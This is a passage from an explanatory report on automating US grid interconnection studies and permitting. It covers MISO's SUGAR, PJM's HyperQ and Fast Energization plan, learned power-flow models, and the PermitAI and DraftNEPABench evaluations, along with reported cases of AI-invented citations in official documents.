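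MISO uses SUGAR only for power plants, so any benefit to data centers there is indirect. In written answers published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, Pearl Street said that SUGAR could also study large loads such as data centers, but that the company was not working with any utility or grid operator to do so.

### The 10-day benchmark

David Rosner, a member of the federal regulator FERC, publicized the result in March 2025, when he wrote to six grid operators that an automated tool had taken 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years, with "largely similar results". In a June 2025 opinion in FERC's *Docket No. ER25-1594-000*, he identified the tool as SUGAR and quoted a paper in which MISO reported that SUGAR matched more than 99 percent of the constraints found by MISO's existing software. A constraint is a line or other piece of equipment that would exceed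 its limits.

MISO did the measuring itself, on Phase 1 of its 2021 cycle. It knows its own studies best, but it had also chosen the product it was testing. In answers published by ESIG, MISO gave the exact match as 99.2 percent and said the original study had taken about 600 days from the official start of Phase 1 to its final results. The 600 days exclude Phase 2 and any restudies.

Those 600 days probably included time spent waiting for data, reviewing results and correcting mistakes, and any new study would also need some of that time. MISO's use of SUGAR on a live cycle is a better test. Using SUGAR, MISO delivered Phase 1 results for the 2023 cycle in about 90 days, according to Campbell and colleagues, while earlier cycles had taken more than two years. That is slightly faster than the 100 days MISO had planned, but nine times as long as the benchmark.

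The 2023 cycle was also easier to study. It had 351 requests, fewer than half as many as the 2022 cycle, partly because new withdrawal penalties led about half the projects to leave before Phase 1 began. Some of the improvement is therefore due to stricter rules. The 2022 cycle is also an imperfect comparison because MISO brought in SUGAR only toward the end of that cycle's Phase 1, which ran for more than 27 months, from March 2023 to July 2025.

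The match rate measures the share of the old software's constraints that SUGAR also found. It doesn't measure how many extra constraints SUGAR reported, or whether the two methods chose the same upgrades or divided the costs the same way, all of which matter to developers. In a study with 1,000 constraints, a 99.2 percent match would leave eight unmatched, and a single overloaded line can require an expensive upgrade.

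Upgrade costs vary widely between projects. In the 2022 results, MISO assigned $263 million ($877 per kilowatt) to a 300-megawatt wind farm at Ellendale, North Dakota, and $28 million ($94 per kilowatt) to another wind farm of the same size. These early estimates assume that every project in the cycle goes ahead, so many will change as projects withdraw.

Developers still have to act on the estimates at the end of Phase 1, when they must either make a payment based on their assigned upgrade costs or leave the queue. Campbell and colleagues report that some developers consider SUGAR's upgrade results less certain than those from other tools, and worry that correcting errors later will use up the time saved at the start. MISO wrote that it had considered few alternative upgrades in Phase 1 of the 2022 cycle, and that the companies that own the lines might not have fully reviewed the proposed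 upgrades.

MISO lets developers suggest alternatives and gives them access to its models. It says developers can use the models to reproduce the results with any standard power-flow software. The dispute should become easier to settle once a full cycle has completed the new process, because developers can then compare the Phase 1 estimates with the final costs.

### Why the cycles are still late

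In January 2026 MISO postponed its 2022, 2023 and 2025 cycles by a few months, and it announced further delays every month until at least June. Vish Sankaran of the energy company Engie said at the Energy Department's June meeting that five cycles were then open at once. MISO had skipped the 2024 cycle to work on the backlog.

| Cycle | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Two projects still in restudy |
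| 2021 | In Phases 2 and 3, with some agreements in progress |
| 2022 | In Phases 1 and 2, with about 52 gigawatts remaining |
| 2023 | In Phases 1 and 2, with about 37 gigawatts remaining |
| 2025 | In Phase 1, with about 78 gigawatts |

MISO expected to finish the 2021 cycle in 2026 and the others in 2027. Even on that schedule, the 2022 cycle will have taken about four years from the start of its studies.

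The main cause of the backlog is probably the chain of restudies that withdrawals set off. Withdrawals from one MISO cycle can lead to restudies in later ones, because the model for the 2023 cycle includes the plants and upgrades from 2021 and 2022. Westphal attributes the backlog to late withdrawals from the 2019 to 2021 cycles, which forced restudies and kept MISO from processing later cycles. The 2023 cycle's schedule kept slipping after SUGAR had delivered the Phase 1 results, which supports this explanation.

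The work that remains manual also takes time. Phase 2 adds short-circuit studies, which check whether circuit breakers can handle the current during a fault, and stability studies, which simulate how plants behave in the seconds after a fault. Engineers must also study the effects on neighboring grids. SUGAR does none of this, and when MISO answered ESIG's questions, it had no plans to use SUGAR in Phases 2 or 3. MISO hoped that a faster Phase 1 would leave more of the year for the later studies.

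Poor data also slow the automated part of the studies. Developers submit plant data in inconsistent forms, which makes the models harder to solve, and MISO is now standardizing what they must send. RTO Insider's *MISO’s 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again* reports that the 2022 and 2023 cycles fell behind while MISO was still trying to get results from its new automated process. Some of the delay may therefore come from the switch to new software, and that part should fade with experience.

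Transmission owners can also delay a cycle. In an older schedule, MISO attributed delays to the difficulty of building models for such a large queue, a withdrawal after a restudy was complete, and late work by the utility Ameren. Of these three, SUGAR now does only the model building.

Late withdrawals are hard to prevent because developers learn their final costs so late. Sankaran described a project from the 2020 cycle whose costs rose during a restudy because of an effect on a neighboring grid that hadn't appeared in any earlier report. Developers in that cycle now realistically expect their projects to start operating in 2030 or later. Sankaran estimated that the developer of a 200-megawatt project must commit nearly $2 million before the first study and would lose more than 85 percent of it by withdrawing during the contract talks. Such penalties encourage developers to withdraw weak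 projects early, but they don't help when the upgrade costs of a good project suddenly double.

MISO has also limited the size of new cycles to half of peak demand, starting with the 2025 cycle. The limit kept that cycle to about 78 gigawatts and pushed another 31 gigawatts into the next one. S&P Global reported in February 2025 that MISO aimed to process projects within a year by the 2028 cycle. Smaller cycles and a faster Phase 1 make that goal more realistic, but only once MISO has cleared the older cycles. Campbell and colleagues recommend that MISO not start the 2026 cycle until it has dealt with the 2022 cycle.

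The total queue has not clearly shrunk. S&P Global (2026) counted 271 gigawatts in MISO's queue, up from 241 in 2023, while Sankaran put the active cycles at about 200. The two counts probably include different projects. As of March 2026, another 75.6 gigawatts had signed agreements but were not yet operating.

MISO studies some plants separately from its standard queue. MISO (2026) told FERC that this program, the Expedited Resource Addition Study, gets plants an agreement in significantly less time. It accepts up to 68 projects that a state regulator or similar authority has certified as necessary. MISO studies them one at a time, without waiting for the older cycles, and finishes in months, which shows how much of the usual wait comes from a project's place in line. Gas plants made up almost 4.3 of the first 5.3 gigawatts selected. Other developers object that these projects may use up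 transmission capacity that developers in the regular queue were counting on.

Rosner argues that automation could change the queue's rules as well as its speed. Hickory Wind, a project in PJM's territory, applied in 2016 and signed an agreement in 2022. A new zoning rule then forced it to move its connection point by less than two miles, and PJM told it to apply again at the back of the line. Grid operators restrict such changes because a restudy normally takes weeks or months and delays other projects. If a restudy took days, they could allow more changes. A change can still raise other projects' costs, so the rules would also have to specify who pays.

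### Learned models in place of the solver

A learned model would replace the power-flow solver. Engineers use a conventional solver to calculate the flows on many thousands of variations of a grid, then train a neural network on the results to predict the flows on new variations. The network is much faster because it predicts the flows directly, while the conventional solver improves a guess step by step. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their coauthors reported in 2023 that their network, PowerFlowNet, ran 145 times as fast as the standard numerical method on a model of the French high-voltage grid, with similar accuracy.

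Grid operators and the US government are exploring machine learning for connection studies. ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to apply it to interconnection planning (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI, is funding tools to make connection studies faster and help grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). PJM is also using AI to read application documents, which doesn't require power-flow calculations.

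A network that is accurate on average can still miss overloads. Suppose a line with a limit of 180 megawatts would actually carry 183. An estimate 2 percent too low puts the flow at 179, so the overload is missed. An estimate that is too high could show an overload where there is none and make a developer pay for an unnecessary upgrade.

A small error rate also matters more when a study tests thousands of outages. If 100 out of 5,000 outages cause an overload and the network catches 99 percent of those 100, it misses one. Using a conventional solver to recheck the flagged cases would remove false alarms but would not find the missed overload.

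Engineers can reduce the risk by using a conventional solver to check every case in which the network predicts that a line will reach 90 percent of its limit. If 600 of the 5,000 cases qualified, the solver would have 88 percent fewer cases to solve, and an overload would go undetected only if the network underestimated it by more than 10 percent. SUGAR already combines a fast approximate calculation with a slower exact one in a similar way, though its approximation is based on physics instead of training data.

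Large errors are most likely when the grid differs from the examples in the training data. This is a particular problem for connection studies because they test plants and lines that do not exist yet. Engineers would need to test the neural network on grids with unfamiliar combinations of new plants, and measure how many overloads it misses as well as its average error.

The consequences of a missed overload also depend on the region's rules. MISO uses its studies to decide which upgrades developers must pay for, so a missed overload could leave the grid without equipment it needs or add a large cost late in the process. Under ERCOT's looser rules, a mistake would more often lead the grid operator to cut a plant's output, so its owner would sell less power than expected. ERCOT also had no backlog of power plant studies in April 2026, so faster calculations may help more with its crowded queue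 for large loads.

A faster solver would save MISO little time in Phase 1. SUGAR's benchmark run took 10 days, while Phase 1 of the 2023 cycle took about 90. If the 2023 calculations took about as long as the benchmark run, even an instant solver would save only about 10 days. Learned models might save more time in stability studies, which need far more computing per case and which SUGAR does not perform.

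Automated studies could also make it practical to examine many possible combinations of withdrawals before they happen. Ten projects can stay or leave in 1,024 combinations, each with its own upgrades and costs. A fast model could estimate the costs for all of them, and engineers could check the most important cases with a conventional solver. Developers would then know in Phase 1 how much their costs might rise if others left, and those who couldn't afford the increase could withdraw before later projects came to depend on them.

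## AI review of applications at PJM, the largest US grid operator

PJM's AI tool, HyperQ, checks the paperwork that developers submit before any engineering calculations begin. SUGAR, which MISO uses, automates the calculations themselves, without machine learning. PJM first used HyperQ in April 2026, on 811 applications for new power plants. Most of the measured improvement in PJM's queue came earlier, from stricter entry rules, more staff and ordinary automation. The longest delays now come after PJM's studies, when developers and utilities have to build.

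### The agreement with Google and Tapestry

In April 2025 PJM announced a multiyear agreement with Google and Tapestry, a project at Google's parent company Alphabet that makes software for electricity grids. PJM (2025) said the goal was to significantly cut the time needed to review applications. Tapestry would build tools for this with Google's cloud service and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

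In a more ambitious part of the agreement, Tapestry would combine the dozens of databases and tools that PJM uses to evaluate requests into a single model of its network, according to Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid*. Page Crahan, who runs Tapestry, said in E&E News' *Google, PJM unveil AI plan to transform electric grid* that planners used separate software for tasks ranging from checking how equipment connects to analyzing a project's economics. A single model might save more time than faster paperwork would, since MISO's engineers had spent most of their time assembling data. But when PJM described its use of AI on connection requests in 2026, it named only HyperQ.

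Google both makes AI tools and buys large amounts of power. PJM quoted Google's head of data center energy alongside Crahan in its announcement, and Google wrote that it was looking for new sources of firm electricity for its own operations. The agreement is therefore an unusually direct example of the suspected feedback loop, since a company that develops AI is using it to speed up the power supply its data centers need. Google would get only part of the benefit, though, because HyperQ handles applications from every developer and new plants also supply Google's competitors and millions of households.

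Google's double role creates a possible conflict of interest. Applications contain developers' land, financing and technical plans, and PJM keeps project details confidential until it accepts an application. A company that buys power could bargain better if it saw those plans early. Contract terms could keep the data from Google's power buyers, but neither company's 2025 announcement describes such terms.

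### What HyperQ does with an application

An application can run to 6,000 pages, according to Latitude Media, though Crahan described reviewers going through "sometimes hundreds". Reviewers check several kinds of material:

- **Site control.** Deeds, leases or other documents must show that the developer has rights to the land.
- **Financing.** The developer has to confirm that it has the money.
- **Signatures and format.** Some documents must be on company letterhead, and many need ink signatures.
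- **Technical data.** Diagrams and a project plan describe what the developer will build.

Site control shows why this takes so long. Suppose a solar developer leases 40 parcels of land from 25 owners. A reviewer has to match each lease to the map, check that it names the right company and lasts long enough, and add up the acreage. If one lease has expired, the developer may have no right to use a parcel in the middle of the site.

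HyperQ processes the documents, compares them with PJM's requirements and flags possible errors. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM uses it to assess site control and find potential deficiencies, which gives staff more time for other work. In April, PJM (2026) said HyperQ was identifying sections of documents for further review and helping to assess them. That leaves the final decision on an application with PJM's staff. Engineers still study how the proposed plant would affect the grid and decide which network upgrades it needs.

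The time this saves depends on how much staff trust the results. Suppose 200 of the 811 applications had a serious deficiency and HyperQ caught 95 percent of them. If staff read only the flagged sections, 10 deficient applications would get through. If one of those projects later dropped out because it lacked land, engineers might have to redo part of the study. If staff read everything again, they would catch more errors but save little time. A reasonable compromise would be to check all the flagged sections and a random sample of the rest, which would also show how often HyperQ misses something.

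### The claim that weeks became minutes

The best-known claim about HyperQ, that it does in minutes what normally takes weeks, comes from the Google-sponsored Latitude Media article, which appeared before PJM had started using the tool. The minutes probably cover only the software's processing. Staff then have to review what it flagged, developers have to correct their documents, and staff have to check the corrections.

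PJM has been more cautious. In April 2026, it said it expected HyperQ to reduce study times and would evaluate the effect throughout the first cycle. It was still planning that evaluation in August, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). Khan's October article gave no figure for the time saved.

Even instant application checks would shorten PJM's process by at most about one-sixth. PJM closed the application window on April 27 and announced the accepted projects 98 days later, on August 3. It expects to finish the cycle in 2028, at least 20 months after the window closed. The real saving would probably be smaller. PJM did not plan to post the grid model for the summer peak until August 28, or the other two models until September 11, so finishing the checks in May might not have started the studies any sooner.

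The "weeks" in Google's claim are also unlikely to mean full-time work on each application. At two weeks each, 811 applications would keep about 116 people busy for all 98 days. The figure more likely includes the time each application spends waiting for review. If so, HyperQ may shorten the wait considerably but save fewer hours of work than the claim implies.

Duke Energy, a utility that serves the Carolinas, Florida and parts of the Midwest, also uses AI for parts of the connection process. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that both Duke and PJM are finding success with it. Streamlining one part of the process does not necessarily mean that plants start operating sooner, but Duke has more control over the later steps than PJM, which doesn't own the lines it runs and relies on other companies for construction. In the Carolinas, Duke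 studies new connections, owns the lines and serves the data centers. If AI frees some of its engineers, Duke can move them to upgrades or large-load studies.

### The first study cycle

PJM's first cycle under its reformed process lost almost a quarter of its projects before the studies began.

| Stage in 2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Applied by April 27 | 811 | 220 GW |
| Accepted, announced August 3 | 715 | 201.5 GW |
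| Entered the first study phase on September 28 | 617 | 168.6 GW |

The 617 projects include 265 batteries and 124 gas plants, according to PJM (2026), but gas makes up almost half the capacity, at 81.1 gigawatts. Batteries account for 50.1 gigawatts, nuclear for 17.6 and solar for 9.4. Solar applications fell from 142 to 101, the largest percentage drop among the main types.

Many more projects will probably leave the new cycle. PJM has processed more than 300 gigawatts of projects since 2020, and projects totaling 103 gigawatts signed interconnection agreements. If about a third of the new cycle's capacity also reached agreements, that would be roughly 57 gigawatts. The stricter entry rules should raise that share. PJM will not know the actual share until 2028, when it expects to finish the cycle.

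### How much came from rules, staff and AI

PJM began its reform in July 2023 with a backlog of about 200 gigawatts of projects. By April 2025, when it announced the agreement with Google, it had already dealt with about two-thirds of the backlog, leaving 67 gigawatts. It cleared the rest before HyperQ handled its first cycle.

The studies had become more predictable too. FERC allows PJM 540 days for a study cycle, and PJM completed the first transitional group in 544, according to RMI, a clean energy think tank. RMI expects projects to take about 1.75 years from entering the queue to the end of the studies, still well above the one year that grid experts consider efficient.

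Much of the earlier speed-up came from extra staff. In a presentation for PJM, Bielak (2025) reported that automation and a doubling of staff had together cut processing time by 60 percent, which would shorten a 100-day task to 40 days. If doubling the staff halved the time to 50 days, automation would account for the other 10 days saved. Automation may have contributed more, because new employees need training and some work is hard to divide. If the extra staff had cut the time only to 70 days, automation would account for the other 30. PJM had not started using HyperQ, so it did not contribute to this result.

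The entry rules also explain most of the drop from 811 projects to 617. HyperQ may have helped staff find missing documents, but a missing lease matters only because PJM requires proof of site control. PJM also refunds the readiness deposits of developers who withdraw before the first study phase, which gives those with doubtful projects a good reason to do so. Without AI, PJM would probably have removed most of the same projects, though perhaps more slowly.

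No one can yet quantify HyperQ's contribution. Based on the evidence so far, nearly all the measured improvement comes from rules, staff and earlier automation. HyperQ has probably saved staff time but has not clearly shortened the cycle. PJM could measure the tool's contribution by comparing the hours spent on each application, and the errors missed, with and without it. When PJM announced the agreement, the business group Advanced Energy United wrote in *PJM and Google Team Up to Modernize the Grid* that the tool was promising, "especially if paired with continued policy reform".

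### Signed projects that developers have not built

At the end of September 2026, PJM had 49 gigawatts of projects with signed agreements. It says developers are not building many of them at all, and that state permitting and supply chain backlogs are slowing others. In February, PJM (2026) counted about 57 gigawatts with agreements and no studies left to complete, and in August it counted 51.

The total falls when a plant starts operating or a developer withdraws a project. ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds* reports that PJM added 4.8 gigawatts in 2024 and 2.8 in 2025. Even at the 2024 rate, only about 3 gigawatts would have started operating between February and September. Withdrawals therefore probably explain much of the decline, unless construction sped up sharply in 2026. At the 2025 rate, completing the remaining 49 gigawatts would take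 more than 17 years.

Of the US projects that signed agreements between 2000 and 2022, 41 percent later withdrew, according to Berkeley Lab data cited in St. John's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*. At that rate, PJM would lose 20 of its 49 gigawatts. PJM's spokesperson told St. John that PJM would love to see all the projects built but has no authority to make that happen.

The 49 gigawatts would also help data centers less than the total suggests. According to St. John, just under 5 gigawatts are gas plants and a similar amount are batteries that could be ready to build. Most of the other 39 gigawatts or so are wind and solar. Under PJM's method for estimating a plant's contribution at peak demand, 39 gigawatts of solar would count as about 5 gigawatts, and the same amount of onshore wind as about 13. Even so, the added capacity could greatly help a region with a projected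 shortfall of about 6.8 gigawatts, a Reuters figure that Isabel Miller (2026) quotes in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*.

Financing is another obstacle. Developers can borrow more easily once they have a customer under contract, and *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) argues that they need contracts with data centers as well as new transmission. Thomas leads a trade group of power producers, who would benefit from such contracts. But if financing is holding up a plant, a contract with a data center could help it more than a faster study.

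Plants that skip the normal queue also take years to build. In October 2026, PJM approved two battery sites and a gas plant expansion, totaling 2.1 gigawatts, through a separate fast track (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). PJM expects them to be running by mid-2029.

Faster studies could still shorten some later delays. Abraham Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, interviewed developers for a 2024 report on PJM's queue. Many had stopped seeking permits and ordering equipment because they did not know when their studies would end. Inflation and the pandemic then changed the economics of their projects. If developers knew they would get an answer within a year, more of them might do this work during the study. HyperQ and other automation could help indirectly, but only if they made PJM's schedule more reliable.

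### Why network upgrades run late

For St. John's article, Halcyon, a company that uses AI to analyze energy data, compared the schedules of grid projects in PJM's region. It found that utilities were far more likely to be late finishing upgrades for new plants than other grid projects. David Mindham of the developer EDP Renewables said utilities want several years to build even simple upgrades.

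Silverman blames the way utilities earn money. Regulators let a utility recover its grid investments from customers and earn a profit on them, but it earns no such profit on upgrades that developers pay for. Suppose a utility has one transformer and two $30 million projects that need it, one paid for by the utility and the other by a developer. If shareholders fund half of the utility's project and regulators allow a 10 percent return on that half, the utility earns about $1.5 million in the first year. It therefore has a reason to build its own project first.

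Halcyon's finding is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Upgrades for new plants may also run late because the developer asked for more time or a permit is missing. In PJM's tally of requests to move construction milestones, permitting and supply chains each came up at least twice as often as transmission line owners. Utilities' incentives are therefore probably a cause of delay, but not the main one.

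States have some power over this. RMI and a group of environmental legislators proposed that states require utilities to share their upgrade schedules and justify delays at public hearings. Nikhil Kumar of the nonprofit GridLab doubts this would be enough without penalties for missed deadlines. AI could help regulators spot late projects, as Halcyon's analysis shows, but it would not change which projects are profitable.

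### The Fast Energization plan

On November 16, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a new process that would cut study time from two years to one. The filing followed federal orders on large loads, including a June order in which FERC questioned whether PJM's rules dealt with such loads adequately (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*). PJM (2026) calls the plan Fast Energization, although it would speed up the studies and not the construction needed before a project can switch on. PJM acknowledges that study speed is the part its planners can influence.

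The plan would make three main changes:

1. **Joint studies.** PJM would study power plants and large loads together instead of in separate processes.
2. **Earlier commitments.** Developers and large customers would get results from quick initial screenings, then have to meet stricter financial and readiness requirements or leave.
3. **New kinds of service.** Large loads willing to limit their use of the grid could choose a service that reflects this, including a temporary one while utilities build upgrades.

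Studying power plants and data centers jointly can avoid unnecessary upgrades. Suppose a 500-megawatt gas plant and a 500-megawatt data center want to connect at the same substation. If they are studied separately, each might appear to need a new line, one to carry the plant's power away and the other to bring power to the data center. But when both are running, most of the plant's power goes to the data center, so both lines may be unnecessary. The plant will sometimes break down, however, so a data center with firm service would still need enough lines to bring in 500 megawatts. The savings are greatest for data centers that can reduce their demand when the plant is off.

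Studying projects together also makes them depend on each other. If the data center in this example withdrew, the plant would need a way to send its power elsewhere, and PJM would have to study it again. A data center's withdrawal could therefore delay a power plant, or vice versa. PJM is counting on the early screenings and stricter requirements to remove weak projects before that happens. Almost a quarter of the projects in the first cycle left before the studies started, which gives this approach some support, but it is not yet known how many will leave later, when withdrawals do more damage.

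Some large power customers oppose the plan. John Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that what the headline calls a "mega queue" would slow both new power plants and customer connections. Miller directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy electricity. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, gave PJM's board a similar warning in October. Both groups represent companies that want power quickly, so their doubts about the schedule deserve some weight. However, their members would also have to meet the stricter requirements.

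In an earlier round of talks on how to add large loads without running short of power, PJM participants produced 12 proposals. None won a supermajority in an advisory vote, so the board drew up its own plan, which PJM announced in January 2026. Other grid operators that filed reforms in November focused instead on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

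PJM asked FERC to take comments for 60 days and decide within 120 days, which would mean a decision by mid-March 2027. The one-year target is ambitious, given that the first transitional group took 544 days to study. The plan mainly changes PJM's rules, but PJM's strategy calls for new technology as well as simpler procedures, so AI may help it meet the target. The plan could matter more to data centers than HyperQ does, because it would speed up the studies of their own connections as well as those of the power plants that might supply them.

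## AI in environmental review and permitting

In PJM's tally, permitting was the most common reason for moving the construction milestones of projects with signed agreements. AI tools for this stage mostly search, sort and write documents. PermitAI, a US government project that does all three, probably saves staff time, but the evidence so far covers hours of work, not whether permits arrive sooner. AI can do much less about field studies, lawsuits and local votes, which also cause long delays.

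### Which permits a project needs

Most power plants, transmission lines and data centers need approval from state or local officials. Federal agencies get involved when a project uses federal land or money, or needs a federal permit.

| Project | Usual state and local approvals | Common reasons for a federal review |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Zoning or state siting approval; an air permit if it burns fuel | Federal land or wetlands; a federal license for any nuclear plant |
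| Transmission line | A state utility commission's approval of the need and route | Crossing federal land or wetlands |
| Data center | City or county zoning and building permits; an air permit for on-site generators | Federal land or wetlands; often none |

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but not to choose the least harmful option. Bagley (2026) explains in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* how one small part of a private project can make several laws apply. A developer who puts gravel or soil into a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. That permit triggers a NEPA review and a review of effects on historic sites. If the project may affect an endangered species, the Corps must also consult the Fish and Wildlife Service.

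The depth of a NEPA review depends on the expected harm. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that normally have no significant effect. An environmental assessment goes further, and an environmental impact statement is the most thorough. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that 91 percent of energy-related federal actions used categorical exclusions. Long federal reviews therefore apply to a small share of projects, often the largest.

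### Where the time goes

To prepare an impact statement, agency staff or contractors describe the project, its alternatives, the current environment and likely effects. Some of this requires fieldwork, such as a survey of nesting birds, which has to wait for the nesting season. Other agencies comment on the parts they oversee. The lead agency usually publishes a draft, collects public comments and answers the substantive ones in the final version. A 2023 law gives agencies two years to finish a statement, though they can extend the deadline.

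Opponents can then sue, for example by arguing that the agency ignored a reasonable alternative. If they win, a judge can cancel the approval and make the agency redo part of the review. Bagley concludes that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from what agencies and developers do to avoid losing in court. They study more alternatives, consult more experts and write longer documents, so the threat of a lawsuit slows even projects that nobody challenges. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases, which should reduce the risk somewhat.

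A data center on private land may avoid federal review entirely. Its hardest step is often a zoning vote by a county board or city council. A project with every permit may still have to wait for late network upgrades.

### PermitAI

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory began developing PermitAI for the US Energy Department in 2023, first collecting about 28,000 documents from roughly 3,000 projects with environmental impact statements. The laboratory's 2026 presentation, *PermitAI*, reports that the collection now has 140,000 documents from 60,000 projects and includes environmental assessments and categorical exclusions. Clean Air Task Force, which used the public version for its study, counted 120,000 documents and found that data from some key agencies were still limited.

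| Tool | What it does | Time saved, according to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA | Find past reviews and answer questions about them | About 50% in research |
| CommentNEPA | Summarizes public comments and sorts them by topic | 94% on average |
| WriteNEPA | Drafts sections of reviews | Up to about 15%, estimated for general-purpose coding agents |
| EngageNEPA | Lists opportunities for the public to comment | No figure |

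More than 700 people have tested PermitAI's search tools. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says the testers that have joined or are joining include the Interior and Agriculture departments, the Army Corps, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two Commerce Department agencies. The laboratory was still looking for commercial partners or money to develop the technology further, so PermitAI is closer to a large pilot than to a standard part of federal permitting. The laboratory says the tools support experts and do not replace their decisions.

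Google and OpenAI work with the laboratory on the project. As in Google's agreement with PJM, AI developers are helping to speed up approvals for infrastructure they need. *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting*, an article from an advocacy group that wants stronger public oversight, reports that the laboratory intends PermitAI to be used in reviews of projects including power plants and data centers.

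### What the tests found

The 50 percent figure for research comes from a summary of testers' feedback that does not describe a timed comparison. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) introduced an earlier test of whether AI models could answer questions about nine impact statements. This kind of test measures how well a model reads, which matters for search, but provides little evidence of how much time an expert saves.

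**Sorting comments.** *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines with Application to Public Comment* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) compared CommentNEPA with experts on 1,616 letters from four past reviews: a plan for solar power on western public lands, two nuclear license renewals and a rule on migratory birds. CommentNEPA ran without corrections from experts.

CommentNEPA quoted only 23.1 percent of the sentences that experts had marked as part of a substantive comment, but experts had marked 73.7 percent of the sentences it did quote. It found 49.9 percent of the topics that experts had assigned to each letter, and 38.1 percent of the topics it assigned matched theirs. For a letter that experts had filed under four topics, it would typically find two of them and add three others.

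This comparison somewhat understates CommentNEPA's performance. Experts often marked whole passages and filed each under one topic, while CommentNEPA looked for the few sentences that best supported each concern and could file a sentence under several topics. Still, missing half the topics is a serious weakness if staff rely on the results, because an agency that overlooks a substantive objection gives opponents an argument in court. Raab and colleagues also found that CommentNEPA quoted a smaller share of the marked sentences in longer letters, which may contain the most detailed objections.

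According to the laboratory's later presentation, CommentNEPA sorted comments much as experts did in more than ten cases, with average time savings of 94 percent. That figure covers the work before staff write their responses, and it would shrink if staff had to check the results. If 1,000 letters take 15 minutes each to read and sort, the work takes 250 hours, and a 94 percent saving cuts it to 15. Rereading half the letters would add 125 hours, leaving a smaller but still useful saving of 44 percent.

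**Drafting.** In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues tested three coding agents, which are AI systems that can search files and use software tools. Nineteen experts designed 102 tasks based on sections of published impact statements. Each task included instructions and an average of about six references. AI models graded all the drafts from 1 to 5, and experts graded a sample from 25 tasks.

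| Agent | AI graders, overall | AI graders, accuracy | Experts, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.43 |

A score of 3 means the draft is partly correct, and a 4 means it is mostly correct. The drafts usually read well, but their main weakness was accuracy. The experts' scores may overstate how well the agents did, because the experts saw only one of five drafts, the one that the AI graders had rated highest. But the test used models from 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones.

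OpenAI (2026), which helped design the test, reported that the experts estimated agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 percent of drafting time. Agents took 8 to 14 minutes per draft on average, so most of the remaining time is presumably human work, such as checking facts and rewriting. The experts also supplied the right references, whereas in a real review someone has to find them and notice which are out of date.

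OpenAI, which sells AI models and needs more data centers, expects average approval times for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall from months to weeks. That might happen for routine approvals, but the public comment period alone for a major impact statement can easily last a month or more.

### Why rooftop solar is easier

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed SolarAPP+, which automates permits for home solar systems. An installer enters details such as the equipment and wiring, and the software checks them against building and electrical codes. If the design meets every rule, the installer can get a permit immediately, and an inspector later checks the finished system. SolarAPP+ uses fixed rules, so the same design always gets the same result.

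According to Energy Central's *Enhancing US Power Grid by using AI to Accelerate Permitting*, a policy memo from the Day One Project proposes expanding SolarAPP+ and PermitAI to help states and localities process permits faster. The two tools solve different problems. A city can define in advance what makes a rooftop solar system safe, but not whether a 100-mile power line should cross a valley, because that depends on how people weigh farmland, wildlife, views and electricity prices.

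Automating routine permits could help large projects a little by giving staff in small planning offices more time to review them. Software could also check the rule-based parts of a data center application, such as the building's distance from the property line or the electrical design, but county officials would still have to decide whether to rezone the land.

### Invented citations and lawsuits

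Fake citations have already appeared in several official documents:

- A federal judge found that the US health department had built a teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, as Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) blames AI.
- A judge in Michigan reprimanded the Justice Department for a fake legal citation that AI had probably generated, according to OECD's *US Judge Rebukes DOJ for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citation* (2026).
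- South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it because it cited fake research, Rest of World reports.

None of these was an environmental review, but an impact statement can cite hundreds of studies and is more likely than most documents to end up in court. Software can catch some of these errors. CommentNEPA, for example, checks that every quotation closely matches text in the original letter. A similar check could confirm that a cited study exists, but it is harder to check automatically that the study supports the claim.

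Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn AI-assisted actions, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, notes that opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI against it even if the review contains no errors. The firm advises agencies to document how they used AI and how people made the decision. An Interior Department AI order already requires human oversight.

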